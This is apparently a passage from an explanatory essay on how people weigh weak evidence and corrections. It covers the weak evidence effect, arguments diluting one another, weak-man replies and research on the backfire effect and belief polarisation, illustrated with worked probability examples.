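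If that is right, the effect is an error. The credit doesn't make petrol cheaper or batteries worse, so the other reasons for buying an electric car are as good as before. Nobody in the experiment was arguing for electric cars, so it is harder to explain the effect as participants drawing conclusions from what an advocate left unsaid.

Readers of the online discussion *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* thought the participants might still have been right. People should consider why someone told them a fact as well as the fact itself. A participant might reasonably assume that an experimenter describing government support for electric cars would choose the most important measure, in which case a $250 credit suggests that there isn't much support. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) describes another question that could be read the same way. Participants estimated the chance that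 Republicans would win the House of Representatives in 2010, and the weak evidence was that a Colorado newspaper had endorsed one Republican candidate. If that was the best news for the party, its prospects were poor.

The hybrid-car question can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both lead to lower estimates. Their predictions differ when the listener knows how the speaker chose the evidence. If people merely forget other causes, the effect should be the same whether a partisan, a neutral expert or a roll of the dice selected the weak fact. If they infer from the speaker's silence that there is no stronger evidence, the effect should disappear when the speaker had no reason to pick the strongest evidence or didn't know what it was. The results with James's tutor and with McKenzie's unbiased cases support the second explanation, but neither experiment tested whether individual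 listeners' expectations of the speaker predicted the effect in a setting with a clear scale of strength.

### The Stick Contest

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, designed a game in which two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, but a judge cannot. One contestant earns a reward if the judge decides that the sticks average more than 5 inches, the other if the judge decides that they average less. Each may show the judge one stick. The judge knows all of this, so when the contestant who wants "longer" shows a 6-inch stick, the judge can tell that it supports that side, but only weakly.

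A judge who assumes that the contestant picked a stick at random should treat 6 inches as slightly good news for "longer". A judge who assumes that the contestant showed her longest stick learns that none of the other four is over 6 inches, and "longer" becomes very unlikely. If each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches, and sets that average exactly 5 don't count, a judge who started at 50% should end up here:

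| Stick shown by the "longer" side | Credence in "longer" if she picked it at random | Credence in "longer" if it is her longest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 inches | 58% | 3% |
| 7 inches | 66% | 21% |
| 8 inches | 73% | 51% |
| 9 inches | 79% | 74% |

Barnett and colleagues analysed the answers of 723 people. Each participant first imagined being a contestant with sticks of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches and chose which one that contestant would show first. Participants then acted as the judge, rating a stick they were shown on a slider where 50 was neutral. Of the participants, 67% expected the contestant to show the strongest stick first. When they saw a weak stick (6 inches from the "longer" side or 4 from the "shorter" side), they gave an average rating of 34.7, against the contestant who had shown it. The other 33%, who had expected the contestant to hold the strongest stick back at first, averaged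 50.1.

So the effect appeared only among the people who should have shown it. Forgetting other causes can't easily explain this, since both groups saw the same sticks in the same game. The result doesn't show that anyone reasoned perfectly, though. Under the assumptions in the table, a judge who was certain that a 6-inch stick was the longest should have gone to about 3%, not 35%. The people who expected no particular strategy should have moved a little towards the contestant, but they barely moved.

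Part of the gap may come from judges' sensible doubt about whether contestants show their best stick. Barnett and colleagues model this doubt with a parameter, β, for how strongly the judge expects a contestant to favour persuasive evidence. In their model, the probability that a contestant shows a given stick is proportional to a naive judge's credence after seeing it, raised to the power β. If β is 0, every stick is equally likely. As β grows, the contestant becomes almost certain to show her strongest stick, and longer and longer sticks count against her. The best-fitting β was about 2.3. At that value, with the naive credences in the table, a contestant holding both a 6-inch and a 9-inch stick would show the 9-inch stick only about twice as often as the 6-inch one.

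They also compared this model with McKenzie's, in which a judge adjusts her belief according to how far the evidence exceeds or falls short of a reference point. Their model fit slightly better, scoring −16.4 against −13.3 on a standard measure where lower is better, but each score had a standard error of more than 9. A version with a neutral reference point did far worse, at 57.7. The stronger argument for the new model is that it explains why the two groups differed. The reference-point model does not explain this, though its defenders could add the assumption that people who expect a more partisan speaker set a higher standard.

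Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assign people at random to expect strong or weak evidence, so the two groups may have differed in some other way. For example, people who paid less attention might have chosen an odd stick in the first task and left the slider near the middle in the second, which would produce much the same averages. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, and many participants gave thoughtful reasons for expecting a weaker stick. Still, an experiment that trained people to expect one kind of speaker or the other would be more convincing. Everyone also imagined being a contestant before acting as the judge, which may have made them think about strategy more than usual.

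### Blurry photographs

Weak evidence can count against a conclusion even when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. Chikina and Pegden (2022), in *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence*, imagine villagers beside a forest who wonder which legendary animals live in it. They go out with cameras and display their successes in a museum. A visitor who finds no photographs of some animal learns little, since perhaps nobody looked. If she finds thirty blurry photographs of Bigfoot and no clear one, she knows that many people looked and none got a good picture. Bigfoot is then less likely to exist than an animal the museum doesn't show at all.

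Scientific journals are like the museum because they mostly publish studies that find something. Chikina and Pegden assume that the number of studies depends on how interesting scientists find a hypothesis, and that a reader doesn't know how interesting they find it. Each published weak result supports the hypothesis somewhat, because it is more likely if the hypothesis is true. But it also suggests that scientists are interested, in which case a true hypothesis should have produced strong results by now. If the reader is uncertain enough about the level of interest, this second effect is larger, and the weak result counts against the hypothesis.

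They prove this for the case where the reader's uncertainty about interest follows a gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive quantities. Suppose a weak study succeeds 20% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5% of the time if it is false, while a strong study succeeds 90% and 1% of the time. On its own, one weak success favours the hypothesis by 4 to 1. But if the variance of the distribution is more than about 3.5 times its mean, every additional weak success makes the hypothesis less probable. (The paper gives 3.7 because its final calculation mistakenly uses 0.4 instead of 0.2 for the weak study.) If the variance is ten times the mean, and scientists attempt weak and strong studies equally often, each extra weak success roughly halves the odds that the hypothesis is true.

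The same reasoning applies to a heavily criticized claim. Forty weak objections to a vaccine show that many people have been looking for something wrong with it. If a serious fault would have been easy to demonstrate, the fortieth weak objection may make the vaccine look safer than it did after thirty-nine. But if only a twenty-year study could reveal the fault, another weak objection wouldn't make the vaccine look safer, because nobody should expect strong evidence yet, whether or not the fault exists.

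### Whether people present their best case

The economist Bryan Caplan turned this reasoning into general advice in a 2019 post on Econlib. He writes that when someone sends you an article supporting a conclusion, you should ask whether it is stronger or weaker than you would have expected, and become less confident in the conclusion if it is weaker. He adds that you should expect a stronger article from a smarter sender. One of the smartest people Caplan knows regularly sent him links in support of "social justice", and he came to think less of the movement because even this friend couldn't defend it well.

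Caplan also saw that if listeners take silence as a sign that someone has run out of arguments, both sides will argue forever. He suggested earning a reputation for speaking only when you have something new to add, so that listeners take your silence to mean you have already made your case.

One reader, Kevin Jackson, objected that this makes brilliant people the least persuasive. A link that lowers Caplan's opinion of a movement when his friend sends it might raise his opinion if a fool sent it. That isn't absurd in itself, since a remark about punctuality should harm James more when it comes from his maths teacher than from a tutor who hardly knows him. Caplan also counts a brilliant person's belief in something as evidence for it, so the friend's support as a whole could still be worth more than the fool's.

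A commenter named Peter Gerdes made a more damaging reply, that people "virtually never make the best case they can" and that what they post on social media has more to do with their standing among their friends. He gave the example of abortion, where he thought people often post arguments that are easy to dismiss and hardly ever post much better ones for the same position. If the friend would have sent the same links whether or not better arguments existed, P(n given h) and P(n given ¬h) are about equal, and the absence of a better argument is no evidence. Caplan could save his conclusion by showing that his friend was really trying to convince him, but a stream of links on Twitter is poor evidence of that.

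Gerdes also found a flaw in the test. A new study may be weaker than most studies that support its conclusion and still make that conclusion more likely, if the reader hadn't expected anyone to produce a supporting study so soon. The reader has to compare how probable it was that she would receive this argument, at this time and from this person, if the conclusion were true and if it were false. Whether the argument falls short of expectations is a rough guide, and it works best when the argument comes from someone like the campaigner with his inspection files, who had the motive, time and access to find the strongest evidence.

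Even then, listeners may not notice what is missing. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students summaries of six legal cases and asked them to predict how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. Some students read only one side's arguments, and the researchers reminded them repeatedly that the jurors had read both sides. These students could have guessed most of the missing arguments from the background information. Those who read only the plaintiff's side still predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, compared with 9.5 among those who read only the defendant's. Both groups were also more confident than students who had read both sides.

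These students failed to allow for the other side's arguments, which is not quite the same as failing to notice that a speaker has left out stronger arguments of his own. But the experiment casts doubt on whether people routinely ask what they haven't heard. A partisan with a passable argument will often gain from it because his listeners take it at face value. The bias became much smaller when Brenner and colleagues had people judge how strong the opposing side was compared with the side they had read.

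## Whether weak arguments dilute strong ones

Critics usually make more than one argument. Suppose the campaigner writes a second letter, reporting that one of the bridge's supports has cracked and that the deck sagged too far in its last load test. He also mentions that the lane markings have faded. On a scale from 0 to 10, a typical reader rates each of the first two points 8 for strength and the third 2. In some experiments, adding points like the third has made the whole case less persuasive, though the campaigner probably expects it to help a little or make no difference.

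### Adding and averaging

Two simple models make opposite predictions about the faded markings. In the adding model, a listener gives each argument a value and responds to the total. In the averaging model, she responds to the mean.

| Ratings of the points in the letter | Adding | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 8 | 16 | 8 |
| 8, 8 and 2 | 18 | 6 |

The averaging model can't be right in this simple form, because it implies that ten arguments rated 8 persuade no better than one. It works better if it counts the reader's initial opinion as one more item in the average. A reader who starts at 4 moves to 6 after one argument rated 8 and to about 6.7 after two, then drops to 5.5 after the faded markings. A new argument raises her opinion if it rates higher than her current opinion and lowers it if it rates lower.

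The weak evidence effect doesn't easily explain such a drop, because this reader has just seen two better arguments.

### Experiments with mixed lists

Obermaier and Koch (2024), in *The paradox of argument strength*, tested the two models in four experiments, with 156, 173, 118 and 123 participants. Some people read one strong argument for a proposal, and others read the same argument after three or four lesser ones. For a new railway line, for example, the strong argument was that it would cut half an hour from a 90-minute journey. The lesser ones were that the route would have fewer curves, less noise and less vibration. Everyone then rated the proposal on a scale from 1 to 5:

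| Proposal | Strong argument alone | With weak arguments | With moderate arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renovating a cultural centre | 3.88 | – | 4.22 |
| New railway line | 3.75 | 3.47 | – |
| Renovating a swimming pool | 4.32 | 4.04 | – |
| Yearly health check for young adults | 3.56 | 3.11 | 4.07 |

Obermaier and Koch meant the extra arguments about the cultural centre to be weak. The arguments promised another window, better foyer lighting and new terrace tiles. But readers rated them about 3.2 out of 5, and the researchers reclassified them as moderate only after seeing that they had helped. The health check experiment tested this explanation with arguments that students had rated in advance. Three scored below 2, including the offer of a free video about cholesterol, and three scored between 3 and 3.5, including long-term savings for the health system. The weaker three lowered support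 and the stronger three raised it.

The evidence is weaker for the railway. Obermaier and Koch used one-tailed tests, and on the usual two-tailed test their figures give a p-value of about 0.08 for the railway, though the swimming pool and health check results remain significant. The strong argument also kept most of its force. People who read only the three weak arguments for the railway rated it 2.70, so the mixed list would have scored about 3.0, rather than 3.47, if all four arguments had counted equally.

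Other research makes it less clear that adding moderate arguments does no harm. *"Top 10" reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) compared a list of ten reasons to quit smoking, from the US National Institutes of Health, with a version containing only the two strongest. Smokers who read the short list rated their inclination to quit at 5.36 out of 7, against 3.90 for those who read all ten. Yet readers had rated the other eight reasons, such as having better-smelling clothes, at 5.79 out of 7 for seriousness, not far below the 6.61 they gave the top two. Eight lesser reasons may be too many, or the result may be partly due to chance, since only 34 smokers took part. A larger survey, of 107 students, found that ten reasons to vote also did worse than the best three.

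People who write such lists don't seem to expect this. When Weaver and colleagues asked another group which list would persuade more smokers to quit, 88% chose the one with ten reasons.

Dilution also doesn't always occur. The preprint *When Less is More* reports that adding a weak argument made a strong one less persuasive in a first study, but not in a second that tried to replicate it. In a third, the weak argument reduced persuasion when it opposed what people already thought. In the experiment on James's university reference, a remark about his punctuality raised his ratings when it came after strong praise.

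### Whether a rebuttal can have too many points

For years, the popular *Debunking Handbook Part 3* (Cook and Lewandowsky, 2011) warned people who correct false beliefs to keep their replies short. Cook and Lewandowsky wrote that three arguments against a myth work better than twelve, and that twelve can reinforce it. They called this the overkill backfire effect, and argued that people have to work hard to follow a long rebuttal, so a simple myth is more attractive.

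The new edition, *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, 2020), dropped the warning. It reports that only one study had tested the idea directly, and that the study found no such effect. In that study, Ecker and colleagues ran three experiments and found that four to six counterarguments reduced belief at least as much as two did.

The quality of the added arguments could explain why Ecker's longer lists did no harm while Obermaier and Koch's did. Lewandowsky and colleagues say that more *relevant* counterarguments generally reduce misconceptions more. A free video about cholesterol is barely relevant to whether a healthy 25-year-old needs a yearly examination. Both results would make sense if a fifth counterargument helps when it is relevant and hurts when it isn't. An experiment to test this would have to vary both the number and the quality of counterarguments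 to the same claim.

*15 reasons you should read this article!* (Catapano, 2023) describes an older experiment that came close to testing this. Students read either three or nine arguments for a campus policy, all strong or all weak. Those who expected the policy to affect them found nine strong arguments more persuasive than three, but nine weak ones less persuasive than three. Those who didn't expect it to affect them found nine more persuasive either way, apparently because they just noticed that there were a lot of arguments. So a long list of poor objections may persuade people who barely read it but fail with the people who care most.

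The two lines of research also use different baselines. An overkill backfire effect means that a long rebuttal does worse than none, while dilution means only that a long list persuades less than a short one. Every group Obermaier and Koch tested read at least one argument, so their results don't show that saying nothing would have worked better. They also studied arguments in favour of proposals, and a list of objections might work differently.

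Adding more arguments doesn't always help, even when they are all good. Catapano and two colleagues showed people either three or nine reasons to try a brand of iced coffee. Those who saw nine thought the writer knew more about the coffee but was also more biased, and they were no more interested in trying it. With restaurant reviews, people thought a reviewer was both more knowledgeable and more biased as soon as the reviewer posted a second review. Most people expected only one review from each person, so a second seemed like an attempt to persuade them. Newspaper readers expect a letter about a bridge to give several reasons, so the campaigner could probably give three or four before they questioned his motives.

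### Why one bad argument might discredit the rest

If arguments are independent, averaging them looks like a mistake. The lane markings have no bearing on whether a support has cracked, so a reader worried about the crack should still be worried after learning about the markings.

Kokotajlo (2023), in *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*, discusses Ronny Fernandez's view, posted on Twitter, that people tend to judge a claim by the average quality of the arguments for it, and that this is sometimes sensible. Someone who offers a terrible argument probably isn't good at judging arguments, so his best one is more likely to have a hidden flaw. He may also be so keen to persuade that he doesn't care whether his arguments are sound. Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, thought the claim about averaging fitted his experience but asked readers for counterexamples.

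The defence works when a reader has to take the good argument on trust. Suppose she can't check the campaigner's figures from the load test. She thinks 80% of people who write such letters are careful, and that careful writers get their figures right 90% of the time and careless ones 30%, so the figures have a 78% chance of being right. Then she reads that the bridge is also doomed because it opened on Friday the 13th. If 10% of careful writers and 60% of careless ones would include an argument that silly, the chance that this writer is careful falls to 40%, and the chance that his figures are right falls to 54%. If she can check the figures herself, the silly argument should not change her confidence in them.

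This reasoning doesn't justify every case of dilution. Faded markings are a real fault that a careful inspector might well list. Mentioning smelly clothes doesn't make a health agency look less reliable about heart attacks.

Several commenters on Kokotajlo's post proposed other models. One of them, riceissa, suggested that people add arguments up but stop listening once the running total falls below some level of plausibility. On this model, order matters. A reader who meets the Friday the 13th argument first may stop before reaching the cracked support, while a reader who meets it last has already taken the crack into account. Obermaier and Koch always put the weak arguments first, so some of their participants could have lost interest before the strong one. But Kokotajlo usually began with his most important reasons for expecting advanced AI soon, and still thought he would have persuaded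 more people by stopping after two.

Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, proposed a mixture, in which A, B and C are weights that differ between people:

strength of the case = A × best argument + B × sum + C × average

Adding a point rated 2 to two points rated 8 raises the sum by 2 and lowers the average by 2, so it hurts the case if C is larger than B. Adding a point rated 6 instead raises the sum by 6 and lowers the average by only two-thirds, so it helps if C is less than nine times B. Someone whose C is four times B would therefore respond badly to weak additions and well to moderate ones, as people did in the health check experiment. But a formula with three adjustable weights can fit many results, and nobody in the discussion tested this one.

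A third commenter, Dagon, thought a rational listener should break arguments down into the evidence behind them and count each piece once, rather than combine the arguments by strength or number. If the crack caused the deck to sag, the campaigner's two strong points overlap, and the second is worth less than its rating of 8.

### Answering only the weakest point

A weak argument also gives opponents something easy to attack. Kokotajlo noticed that as soon as he said something slightly dubious, people would focus the whole discussion on it. If he couldn't convince them on that point, they rejected everything else he had said. Similarly, the engineer could reply to the campaigner's letter by announcing that the council will repaint the lane markings next week. Readers who see only her reply may think she has dealt with his case.

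The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey call this a weak man. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, lists it as one of Aikin and Casey's three types of straw man, along with distorting an opponent's argument and making up an opponent's view. It is the hardest of the three to catch, because the opponent did make the argument and the reply may quote it accurately. The reply misleads only if it treats that argument as the main one.

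Whether it is fair to answer only the weakest point depends partly on how the arguments are related. If a conclusion needs every step of an argument, refuting one step is enough. Three independent steps with probabilities of 90%, 90% and 20% have a 16% chance of all being true, so the critic is right to go directly to the third. If the arguments are separate reasons for the same conclusion, refuting the weakest leaves the others untouched. The engineer's reply would also be fair if the markings were what most residents were worried about, or if she said that she had not yet looked into the crack.

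People often comment only on the one sketchy thing somebody said, without meaning to mislead anyone. As riceissa pointed out, this is tempting because agreeing with the rest doesn't seem to add anything. To avoid this, riceissa suggested giving an overall opinion along with the specific objection. For example, "You're right about the crack, but the markings don't matter" takes only slightly longer to write than the objection alone.

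In experiments with arguments about giving to charity, Younis found that people considered speakers less trustworthy and less reasonable when those speakers misrepresented an opponent. The experiments compared distorted restatements with accurate ones and with no restatement, so they don't show whether audiences also think less of a speaker who accurately quotes a minor point and ignores the major ones. Someone who hasn't read the original letter would have no way to notice the omission.

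### When weak arguments rouse supporters

A weak argument can also help a cause by making supporters want to make better ones. Akhtar, Paunesku and Tormala (2013) showed 165 Americans either strong or weak arguments for re-electing Barack Obama, supposedly made by other voters. Scientific American's *Winning Hearts with Weak Arguments* quotes a strong one that credited him with progress on a broken economy and two wars, and a weak one that praised his daughters as "absolute darlings". Obama's supporters were more willing to persuade others to vote for him after reading the weak arguments, apparently because they thought they could argue better.

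The effect was limited to certain people. *How weak arguments can make a more effective call to arms* (Jarrett, 2013) reports that argument quality did not affect the intentions of Obama's opponents. In another study, the researchers told some supporters that they were skilled debaters and others that they were only average, whatever their real ability. Weak arguments motivated only the second group. In a third study, about a plan to make a school cafeteria vegetarian, weak arguments against the plan motivated only opponents who had been unsure of their view. In a fourth, which measured actions as well as intentions, unsure opponents of the plan wrote longer messages against it after reading weak arguments.

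This doesn't mean the weak arguments convinced anyone. The researchers compared weak arguments with strong ones, so part of the difference may be because strong arguments left supporters feeling they had nothing to add. A longer message also isn't necessarily a better one. But if the campaigner's letter about faded paint embarrasses a hesitant ally who is a structural engineer, the engineer may soon send the town a much stronger case against the bridge.

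## Whether correcting believers makes them believe more

Even a sound correction might strengthen belief in a false claim if believers take it as an attack on their side. Suppose the mayor championed the bridge, and the mayor's opponents have spent a year calling it unsafe. When the engineer publishes her inspection report, they may feel that accepting it would mean giving in to the mayor. They look for reasons to reject it, find several, and end up more certain that the bridge is dangerous.

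The worldview backfire effect is the idea that correcting a false claim makes people believe it more when the correction threatens their politics or identity. (Another proposed backfire effect comes from repeating the claim, whatever people's politics.) The idea became famous because of one small experiment about the Iraq war, but larger experiments have mostly failed to find the effect.

### The weapons experiment

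The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran the experiment in autumn 2005 and published it in 2010. They gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest an invented news story about a speech by President George W. Bush. In it, Bush defended the invasion of Iraq by saying there had been "a real risk" that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some students read a version that also described the Duelfer Report, in which American inspectors concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction before the invasion and no active programme to make them. All the students then rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that Iraq had had such weapons.

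On average the correction made no difference, but it had opposite effects on students with different politics. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who read the uncorrected story agreed that Iraq had the weapons, compared with 64% of those who read the correction. Among the other students, 22% agreed without the correction and 13% agreed with it. In Nyhan and Reifler's statistical model, which used the full five-point scale, the correction lowered the ratings of very liberal students by about 0.8 points and raised those of very conservative students by about 1.3.

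Nyhan and Reifler doubted that distrust of the press could explain this, because a student who distrusted the story could have ignored the correction and kept her belief unchanged. They suggested that people argue in their heads against unwelcome information, and that someone who argues hard enough can end up with more reasons for her view in mind than she started with. The believer in Freedonia made a similar mistake when he repeated his old reasons after every objection and counted them again.

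The groups were small, though. If the corrected conservatives had agreed as often as the uncorrected ones, only about four of them would have answered differently. A two-tailed test on the percentages alone gives a p-value of roughly 0.06 to 0.08, depending on how the 33 students split between the groups. The result from the full scale, however, was clearly significant.

In spring 2006 Nyhan and Reifler tried again with 197 students and three false claims, including a simpler version of the weapons question:

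| False claim | Group expected to resist | Effect of the correction on that group |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had the weapons (2005) | Conservatives | Belief rose |
| Iraq had the weapons (2006) | Conservatives | Belief fell |
| Bush's tax cuts increased government revenue | Conservatives | Belief rose |
| Bush banned stem cell research | Liberals | No significant change |

Among 60 conservatives, agreement with the tax claim was 36% without the correction and 67% with it. The weapons effect, however, had reversed within months. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that conservatives had come to care less about the war, so they looked separately at the students who called Iraq the country's most important problem. The correction didn't work on the conservatives in that group, but there were only eight. A further experiment, on a claim about Afghanistan from a Michael Moore film, found no significant effects.

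The change of wording could also explain the reversal. In 2005 the students rated a statement that Iraq had a weapons programme and large stockpiles, "but Saddam Hussein was able to hide or destroy these weapons" just before American troops arrived. Suppose a student thinks there is a 30% chance that Iraq had weapons and left them where inspectors would find them, a 30% chance that it had weapons and hid or destroyed them, and a 40% chance that it had none. Learning that inspectors found nothing rules out the first possibility, which raises the second to 43% and the third to 57%. Her confidence that Iraq had weapons has fallen from 60% to 43%, but she should now agree *more* with the survey statement, because it describes the second possibility.

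This can't be the whole explanation, because the inspectors had concluded that the stockpiles didn't exist, not merely that they couldn't find them, and the tax question had no clause about hiding anything. But a correction can work and still appear to backfire because of how the question is worded.

### Larger tests

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2016), Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They expected to find backfire among both liberals and conservatives, and chose polarising issues to provoke it. For example, they corrected Hillary Clinton's remark about an "epidemic of gun violence" with figures showing that gun violence had fallen by about half in 20 years. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved people's answers on 85% of issues for liberals, 96% for moderates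 and 83% for conservatives.

The weapons question was the one exception. Wood told Poynter (2016) that they had reproduced the backfire with the original, "convoluted" wording but not with a simpler question. He was discussing an earlier draft, which covered 36 issues and 8,100 people. The abstract of the later version says that no correction could trigger backfire, presumably because the effect disappeared when the question was clear.

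Politics still affected how much people changed their beliefs. Wood told Poynter that people were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other party. Corrected participants knew more than uncorrected ones but had much the same policy preferences.

Haglin (2017), in *The limitations of the backfire effect*, also found no backfire of any kind after repeating a different Nyhan and Reifler experiment, about flu vaccines, with the same method and questions. In the original experiment, the correction had made people who were very worried about side effects less willing to get vaccinated. By the definition used here, a correction that lowers belief in a myth has not backfired, even if it makes people less willing to get vaccinated.

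Donald Trump's statements might seem a better test of loyalty than vaccines. In both experiments in *Processing political misinformation* (Swire, Berinsky and colleagues, 2017), people believed his false statements less after a correction than before it. Porter and Wood (2019) found in *False Alarm* that corrections worked less well on Republicans when a false statement came from Trump than when an identical statement came from someone else, but that corrections still made people more accurate, even when the corrected politician belonged to their own party.

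Nyhan came to a similar view in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), arguing that later research and press coverage exaggerated how general the 2010 finding was, and that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. If so, false beliefs must survive for other reasons. Nyhan recommends preventing false claims from becoming part of a group's identity, and getting politicians and the media to stop reinforcing them.

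### How noise can look like backfire

Some of the original backfires may have been measurement errors. Suppose everyone in a group believes a false claim to the same degree, 5 out of 10, and a correction lowers everyone's belief to 4. People don't report their beliefs perfectly, so each answer is equally likely to be too low, right or too high. The size of the errors then determines how many people seem to have moved the wrong way:

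| Size of the errors | Seem to believe more | Seem unchanged | Seem to believe less |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 point | 11% | 22% | 67% |
| 2 points | 33% | 0% | 67% |

With two-point errors, the correction seems to have backfired on a third of the group even though it worked on everybody. The apparent backfire is larger if a researcher examines only people who began with low ratings. Those who first answered 3 will answer 2, 4 or 6 the second time, for an average of 4, so their belief appears to have risen by a point. This is regression to the mean, which can mislead researchers who compare people's answers with their own earlier ones.

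Nyhan and Reifler compared separate groups, so regression to the mean can't explain their results. But small groups also differ by chance. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average answers of two groups of 16 people drawn from the same population will differ by more than 0.4 points about a third of the time. A researcher who checks several subgroups will often find one in which the correction seems to have strengthened the belief.

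In their 2020 review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that reports of worldview backfire came almost entirely from subgroups, which differed from study to study. One study found it in Republicans, another in Republicans with a strong interest in politics, and another in politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin. Many studies also relied on a single question, which usually gives a noisier measure than the average of several. Across the review's studies of worldview and familiarity backfire, 37% of single-question measures showed a backfire, compared with 8% of measures that combined several questions.

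In their 2022 experiments, Swire-Thompson and colleagues tested whether apparent backfire is connected to noise in people's ratings. Participants rated 21 false statements twice, and the researchers measured each statement's reliability by how closely the two ratings matched among people who saw no correction. Corrections seemed to backfire more for less reliable statements, with correlations of −0.61 in one experiment and −0.73 in the other. Differences in reliability therefore accounted for about 37% and 53% of the variation in backfire between statements.

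The worldview explanation had less support. Corrections were no more likely to backfire on statements people considered important, either to themselves or to society. In the second experiment, they were less likely to backfire on statements people had believed strongly, which regression to the mean would produce. There was no statement for which significantly more people raised their ratings after a correction than without one.

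People with no settled opinion can also give unreliable answers. Most Americans probably have no firm view about whether Marmite contains meat, so their answers may change from week to week even if the question is clear. These experiments also didn't measure how closely each statement was tied to anyone's political identity, so they don't rule out that a correction aimed at someone's identity could backfire.

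### Moving apart on mixed evidence

People discussing backfire often cite a much older experiment, which tested the effect of mixed evidence rather than a correction. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Afterwards, supporters were more convinced that it deters crime and opponents were more convinced that it doesn't, an effect psychologists call polarisation.

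Polarisation can happen without backfire. Everyone in the experiment read one study that supported their view and one that opposed it, so a participant could have become surer because of the supporting study while giving the opposing one too little weight. In a backfire, the opposing study would make her surer on its own.

Lord and colleagues also asked people how much their views had changed, rather than calculating the change from ratings before and after. A supporter of the death penalty might rate it 7 out of 10 both times, yet sincerely report that she has become more convinced because she has just enjoyed finding flaws in the study that opposed her view. Comparing her ratings avoids this problem, but it can miss real polarisation among people who start at the top of the scale, because their ratings can't rise.

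Later experiments have given conflicting results. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006) found that people's attitudes grew stronger after they read balanced sets of arguments on contentious issues. But Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) ran three large experiments, including one on the death penalty, and found no sign that unwelcome evidence moved people away from the position it supported.

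### When moving apart is rational

Even if polarisation is real, it need not be a mistake. Suppose the town council publishes a report saying that the bridge is safe. An honest council would publish such a report 80% of the time if the bridge were safe and 10% of the time if it were not. A dishonest council would publish one only 30% of the time if the bridge were safe, because it wouldn't bother, but 90% of the time if the bridge were unsafe, to cover up the danger. Two residents agree on all these figures, and both think the council's honesty has nothing to do with the bridge's condition. They disagree only about how likely the council is to be honest and how likely the bridge is to be unsafe:

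| | Trusting resident | Suspicious resident |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the council is honest | 90% | 20% |
| Probability of the report if the bridge is safe | 75% | 40% |
| Probability of the report if the bridge is unsafe | 18% | 74% |
| Credence that the bridge is unsafe, before the report | 30% | 60% |
| Credence that the bridge is unsafe, after the report | 9% | 74% |

Both residents follow Bayes' rule, yet the same report drives them further apart. The suspicious resident's response is a rational backfire. Nyhan and Reifler were right that simple distrust can't make a correction backfire. If the resident thought the council would publish the same report whatever the condition of the bridge, he should ignore it and stay at 60%. The report backfires only if he thinks a reassuring report is more likely when the council has something to hide.

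*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) proves which kinds of situation allow two rational people to move in opposite directions on the same evidence. If they agree on how probable the evidence is when the claim is true and when it is false, they use the same likelihood ratio, so they have to move in the same direction. This holds even if they began far apart, as the reader and her neighbour did when they learned that the inspection had found no cracks. They can't rationally move towards each other from opposite sides either, although psychologists have usually treated convergence as reasonable and divergence as a bias.

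The same evidence can move two people's beliefs in opposite directions when they disagree about something other than the truth of the claim that affects the evidence or connects it to the claim. Jern and colleagues give the example of two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both can see that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is better.

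They offer a similar explanation of the death penalty experiment. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty assumes that researchers tend to find what they already believe, and that most researchers oppose it. She would then expect to see studies against the death penalty whether or not it works, so such a study gives her little information. A favourable study is more surprising, so she should give it more weight. An opponent who thinks most researchers favour the death penalty should give more weight to a study against it.

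That explanation requires supporters and opponents to have opposite ideas of what most researchers think, and nobody asked the 1979 participants whether they did. So the proof shows that polarisation can be rational, but not that it was for these participants. To test whether political loyalty itself distorts judgment, an experimenter has to change how strongly people feel about their party without changing their other beliefs.

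### Evidence in a hostile setting

Jin Woo Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, did this in the second of two experiments, which together included 6,020 Americans. Both experiments concerned the Affordable Care Act, the health care law that President Barack Obama signed. Kim used only evidence about health costs, which Democrats and Republicans considered equally important, to make it less likely that differences in values explained their reactions.

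In the first experiment, 1,514 people read an unrelated article or one of four articles about the law. Two argued that the law was slowing the growth of health costs and two that it was speeding up that growth, with either strong or weak evidence. Unwelcome articles moved both Democrats' and Republicans' beliefs about costs and attitudes to the law in the direction of the evidence. Weak evidence also moved people, but less than strong evidence did. On average, reading the same article reduced the gap between the parties' attitudes by about 4 percentage points.

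The second experiment, with 4,506 people, added hostility. Before reading anything about the law, some participants wrote about why they were dissatisfied with their own party. Others wrote about why they preferred it and what they disliked about the other one. They then read an article that was either polite or insulting. The insulting article in favour of the law, for example, called the Trump administration "irresponsible and despicable". Kim counted the setting as calm only if people had criticised their own party and then read a polite article. The effects on attitudes to the law, in percentage points towards the evidence, were:

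| Setting | Welcome evidence | Unwelcome evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 4 | 6 |
| Hostile | 7 | 3 |

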